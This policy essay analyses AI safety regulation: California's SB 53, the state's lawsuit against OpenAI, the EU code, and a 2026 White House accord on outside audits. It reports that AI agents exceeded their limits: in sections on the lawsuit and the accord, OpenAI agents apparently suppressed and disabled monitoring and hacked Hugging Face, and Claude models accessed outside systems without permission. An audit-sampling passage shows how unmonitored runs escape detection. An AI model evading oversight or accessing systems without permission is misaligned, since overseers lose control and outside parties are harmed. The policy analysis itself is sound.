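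California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Yet Bonta accuses OpenAI in the complaint of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which SB 53 forbids when those policies are in the company's framework.

The older laws probably suit the state better. Under SB 53 it can seek a capped fine, while a nuisance claim can lead to a court order changing how the company tests its models. The state can also win a deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law without proving bad faith, so OpenAI could not rely on SB 53's exemption for honest mistakes. Bonta's use of the older laws does not mean he has cleared OpenAI under SB 53. He could still bring a separate case, and the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" business practices lets the state rely on a breach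 of another statute.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. One of the facts in the suit against OpenAI concerns this risk. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it had promised to do about the risk. A company that had promised constant monitoring would be more likely to have broken the law than one that had promised to "consider appropriate controls".

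### Whether legal force weakens promises

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. That gives a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. The framework has to address all ten subjects, so the lawyers cannot drop one, but they can replace "will" with "may" and numbers with adjectives.

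If the law had this effect, frameworks should have become weaker once companies anticipated it. The table lists clauses that companies changed between April 2025 and May 2026. The law took effect in January 2026, between the fourth and fifth changes.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, less careful rivals | No allowance for them | May adjust its own requirements | April 2025 |
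| Anthropic, theft by insiders | Level 3 security covers sophisticated insiders | They are excluded | May 2025 |
| xAI, outside tests of safeguards | Promised in the draft | Dropped | August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, faster AI research | Threshold gives a doubling as an example | No figure | By late 2025 |
| Anthropic, theft by states | Security required before training or release | Security recommended to the industry | February 2026 |
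| OpenAI, loss of control | No risk category | Risk tiers with matching safeguards | May 2026 |

Most of the weakening came before the law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2025 changes before legislators amended SB 53 that July to require published frameworks, so they could hardly have been reacting to that requirement. But they knew European duties were coming, and California had already debated SB 1047, so they may have been anticipating regulation in general.

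Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also removed its pause pledge, fits the theory better because it came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave other reasons, mainly competition and the difficulty of its own requirements, though a company worried about liability might not say so. But in December 2025 it had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. With its legal commitments in another document, it had less reason to weaken the policy for fear of the statute.

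In the last row, by contrast, the law led OpenAI to publish a document with a promise on loss of control that its older framework lacked. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI then broke that promise, but outsiders had a specific text to hold it to.

SB 53's fines are also probably too small to make developers weaken their frameworks much. Suppose a developer gains $3 million a year in extra business by promising 20 days of outside testing, and expects a 10% chance of breaking that promise each year. A maximum fine of $1 million adds $100,000 a year to the promise's expected cost, which is too little to change the decision. Suits for deception can cost far more, but companies already faced that risk before 2026.

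Better evidence would come from comparing companies the law covers with similar ones it doesn't. If firm commitments fell by 30% among covered companies and 25% among the others, the law could explain only about 5 percentage points of the decline. With so few frontier developers, even that gap could easily be due to chance.

More visibly, SB 53 has led companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep two sets of promises, one in a document for regulators and another in what they present as their main or voluntary safety policy. A company could put modest commitments in the first and ambitious ones in the second, then argue that only the first is binding. SB 53's definition of a framework could be used to challenge that argument, because it covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Either way, the law's ban on misleading statements about managing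 that risk applies to both documents.

The same ban could lead companies to say less in public about catastrophic risk, since executives can't mislead anyone about a subject they never discuss. The good-faith exemption reduces that danger. Making promises legally binding may also help employees who want their company to keep them, as Short and Toffel's finding about closely monitored industrial plants suggests. For example, a safety team that asks for 12 more days of testing has a stronger argument if skipping those days is illegal.

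### How the European code differs

In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature instead let the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting. A year later, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

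The code resembles SB 53 in that each signatory writes its own framework. The four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are the four risks that the code requires signatories to assess. But the AI Act itself requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission can therefore object that a framework is too weak, even if the company follows it.

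In California, the company that replaced 20 days of outside testing with testing "where appropriate" is held to the new wording. In Europe, the code generally requires independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe. A signatory must send a changed framework within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. The office can then ask whether the reduced testing still satisfies the Act.

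Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

During the first year, if a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office treated it as acting in good faith and offered to help. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require stronger safeguards. If a developer offers safeguards during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer legally binding without new legislation.

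Little is publicly known about how the office has used these powers. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against a frontier developer. Four months is a short time for such a case, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Early steps, such as requests for documents, usually stay confidential, so the lack of announcements could mean that companies are complying, that the office is negotiating with them, or that it has done very little.

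The AI Office receives more information than California's regulators do, but the public may learn less than it does under California's law. Signatories give the office their full frameworks and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers because California requires companies to publish both their promises and a report on whether they kept them.

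## The 2026 White House accord on outside audits and board review

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company promised to have an outside auditor check its safety controls and a committee of its board oversee the results. The accord sets no penalty for companies that break these promises. California's legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it.

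### What the six companies signed

News reports use two names for the accord. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that day in place of "artificial intelligence". The document has one page of text and one of signatures.

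Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord added xAI, a leading developer that never signed the 2023 White House commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

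The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits". First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Free Press Journal, *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026). Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

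The wording on hacking came after incidents at three of the six companies. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Mascellino mentions a testing incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The board committee also hears directly from safety staff, which gives them a way around executives who ignore their warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The committee works less well where one person can replace the directors, as Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls most of the votes.

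Under the accord, companies "should implement" the four layers. Some reports wrongly changed "should" to "must". "Should" normally introduces a recommendation, but the signers also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. A company that never hires an auditor would therefore break its promise, though one that hires an auditor to examine a small part of its work could argue that it had kept it.

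The companies promised to fix the problem if a model fails an audit, but they set no deadline and did not promise to withhold the model. The four layers are supposed to give the public confidence in the technology, but the companies did not promise to publish anything, and the public has no right to see the results.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and on most theories of promising he was right, because the companies publicly invited people to rely on their word. Existing laws could give it some force. If a company copies the four layers into its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to follow them. If it advertises an audit that never took place, a state could sue it for deception.

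### The December and January deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column of the table gives the minimum that would satisfy each commitment, read literally.

| Deadline | Commitment | Least a company could do |
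|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give existing staff the job |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan with dates it chose |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Adopt standards it wrote |
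| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Try to arrange the meeting |

These commitments are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because each specifies an action and a date. But only the roadmap has to be announced. Outsiders will know that a company has hired an auditor only if the company, the auditor or the White House discloses it, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

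The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. It could also help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. A board committee that meets in January is unlikely to have a finished audit to read.

Some companies were already doing part of this. Anthropic had regular outside reviews, and OpenAI had an internal panel for safety reports. Meeting the accord would take more change at xAI, which in 2025 had dropped its promise of outside testing. By early December, the timetable was the main visible progress, and the first deadline was still more than three weeks away.

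This time, at least, a government body is following the matter. Trump said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force negotiated the deadlines with the companies and can ask in January whether the companies met them, but the accord gives it no penalty to impose if they did not.

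### How an outside audit would work

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company does what it says. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect such audits to reassure outsiders and make AI developers more likely to follow their own frameworks. They also warn of security risks, costs and damage to a company's reputation.

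Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a monitor whenever a model in training or testing can use software tools. The auditor asks for a list of all such runs in the past six months, picks 60 at random and checks the monitor's logs for each. If the company failed to monitor 5% of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If it failed to monitor only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, and the auditor would need to check about 300 runs for a 95% chance. Even rare lapses matter because one unmonitored run may be enough for an agent to escape.

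The calculation also assumes that the list is complete. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not the tests from which its agents escaped. An auditor given only a list of training runs could have checked every one and still missed the problem. To find it, the auditor would have had to compare the list with other records, such as logs of which chips were running and for whom.

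#### Access

Auditors therefore need to see much more than a company publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot show whether developers' safety claims are true, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

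The accord does not specify how much access auditors must get. A company could satisfy it with a two-week review of documents that its own managers selected, or with permanent access to its training systems. More access also increases the risk of theft, since every outsider who can reach a model's weights or security plans is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Auditors can reduce this risk by working in the company's offices and on its computers. Most of them do not need a copy of the weights to check whether a monitor was running.

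Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the models are too complex for a government inspector, they are also too complex for the private auditors in his own accord. An auditor can still check many things without understanding how a model reaches its answers, including whether staff ran a promised test and who approved the release.

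#### Who chooses and pays

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and the company will presumably pay. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to find little wrong. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks a related question, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors.

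An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter how auditors are paid. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

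The Gujarat result suggests that audits can change what companies do, which studies of the American chemical industry's certificates had given reason to doubt. But Gujarat's auditors had a numerical limit to check against and reported to a regulator. Changing how AI companies pay their auditors would remove one reason for leniency, but it wouldn't provide a numerical limit or a regulator to receive the reports.

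In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 addresses the same conflict of interest in financial auditing. It requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to hire the company's auditor, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditing firms. The accord's independent committees could likewise hire the auditors for AI companies, but the accord requires them only to oversee the auditors' work and receive the reports.

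#### The standard

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it plans to monitor half of its agents and does so, it passes. The chemical industry's audits had the same weakness.

A stricter audit would also judge whether the safety framework is good enough. That requires a common standard, which AI developers do not yet have. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and these meetings could develop into a permanent industry standards body, which could update its rules faster than a legislature and would let outsiders compare different companies' audits. But it would also let the largest developers write rules that suit their own methods or that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

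American stockbrokers have a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. It depends heavily on the law, which requires most brokers to join and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to approve most of its rules. A purely voluntary body for AI could lose any member that disliked a decision, and Microsoft and Amazon could ignore it from the start.

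#### Who reads the result

Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, whose members can order changes but also have a duty to the company. Nuclear operators also keep their inspection ratings private, but a regulator that can close a plant backs their inspectors. AI auditors in the United States have no regulator with comparable power to back them.

A company that keeps the full report secret for security reasons could still publish the auditor's name, what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show and whether the company followed its framework. A page or two would be enough, and publishing it would make withholding the rest much easier to defend.

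### When a pledge heads off a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves so that legislators will leave them alone. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this behaviour. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it campaigns, both sides try to influence how strict the law will be. Companies can avoid this by restraining themselves just enough that the public no longer thinks a campaign is worth the effort.

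A simplified version shows how strong a pledge has to be. Let B be the benefit of a strict law to the public, p the chance that a campaign produces one, and C the cost of the campaign. The public will accept a pledge instead if

value of the pledge ≥ p × B − C.

Suppose the law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 20 and have an 80% chance of success. The pledge must then be worth at least 60. Companies may be glad to offer that much if it costs them 50 and they would otherwise expect to lose 80 in lobbying and compliance. The public gets at least what it expected from campaigning, without the uncertainty, so neither side is worse off. If the chance of success is only 30%, a pledge worth 10 is enough. At 10%, a campaign is not worth starting, so the companies need not promise anything.

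Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this with American data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of stricter regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their emissions more. They also worked out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves both the companies and the public better off, counting the money saved on political campaigning.

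That favourable result depends on the public knowing what the pledge is worth. If people give up a campaign for a pledge they believe is worth 60, but the companies' controls are worth only 20, the public loses 40. A reliable audit would reveal the difference before people gave up the campaign. An audit that nobody outside the company can read might make the mistake more likely, because the word "audited" is reassuring by itself.

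The pledge also has to last. A factory that installs equipment to clean its smoke will probably keep it after the campaign ends, but an AI developer can switch off a monitor in an afternoon, and several developers have already rewritten their safety frameworks. The people who decide whether to campaign also may not be the ones at risk. A catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people in countries whose citizens can't vote in American elections.

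### Whether the accord is heading off a law

The threat of a federal law was weak in September 2026. Senators blocked AI bills on the day of the signing, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". In the model's terms, p was low, so companies would be expected to offer a pledge that required little of them. A page of commitments without penalties fits that prediction.

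The low chance of a law also makes it hard to blame the accord for the lack of one. Trump had resisted new rules well before the companies signed, and the bills might have failed without the accord. It may still have made the bills easier to oppose, since a senator could now say the companies were dealing with the problem. Evidence for this would have to come from senators' own accounts or a comparison of their votes before and after the accord.

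State governments were a more serious threat to the companies, and by December the accord did not seem to have held them back. California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the signing, and its officials recommended mandatory independent testing the same month. New York's law is still due to take effect in January.

The accord's signers wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps" in laws or regulations, but they did not say when or promise to support a bill. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied. Basu reports that Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, and describes him as treating the accord as "mission accomplished".

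Earlier pledges made some laws easier to pass. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and a year later California's legislators required it in SB 53. By then most large developers had a framework, so the requirement was easy to meet and hard to call impractical. The accord could likewise make an audit law easier to pass. Once six companies have hired auditors and learned what an audit costs and which records auditors need, legislators will have a much better idea of what they can require.

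The companies' own requests for regulation suggest the same. In *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), OpenAI argued that democratic processes should settle important choices about frontier AI, and counted the earlier White House commitments among the building blocks of a national system. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were also circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

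A company that publishes a plan for a law probably wants some regulation, but it can sincerely want regulation and still want to shape it. A single federal law may also suit it better than a different law in each state. The signers' sincerity will be easier to judge when Congress considers a bill that requires the four layers, especially if the bill adds penalties and makes companies publish the results. A signer that lobbied against such a bill would have to explain why it opposed a requirement to do what it had already promised.

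### Supporters and critics

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary accord, because nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer and a statute could lock in a poor method. Six companies trying different auditors may find a better method if they share what they learn.

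Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports this objection, since the company writes the standards, chooses the auditor and decides how much the auditor can see. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm.

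Pascal's "only" is probably too strong. If an auditor finds a gap in a company's monitoring, the danger falls as soon as the company closes it, whatever the law requires. Wheeler's objection is harder to answer, but the companies could address much of it without waiting for Congress. Their board committees could choose the auditors and publish a short summary of each audit, and nothing in the accord prevents them from doing so by the end of January.

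The accord is still more specific than some other promises of the same period, such as the Dumfries House Principles, an AI pledge from December 2026. A company that has promised to hire an auditor by 31 December will either have one on 1 January or not. General principles rarely allow such a test, and they would give legislators less reason to postpone a bill.
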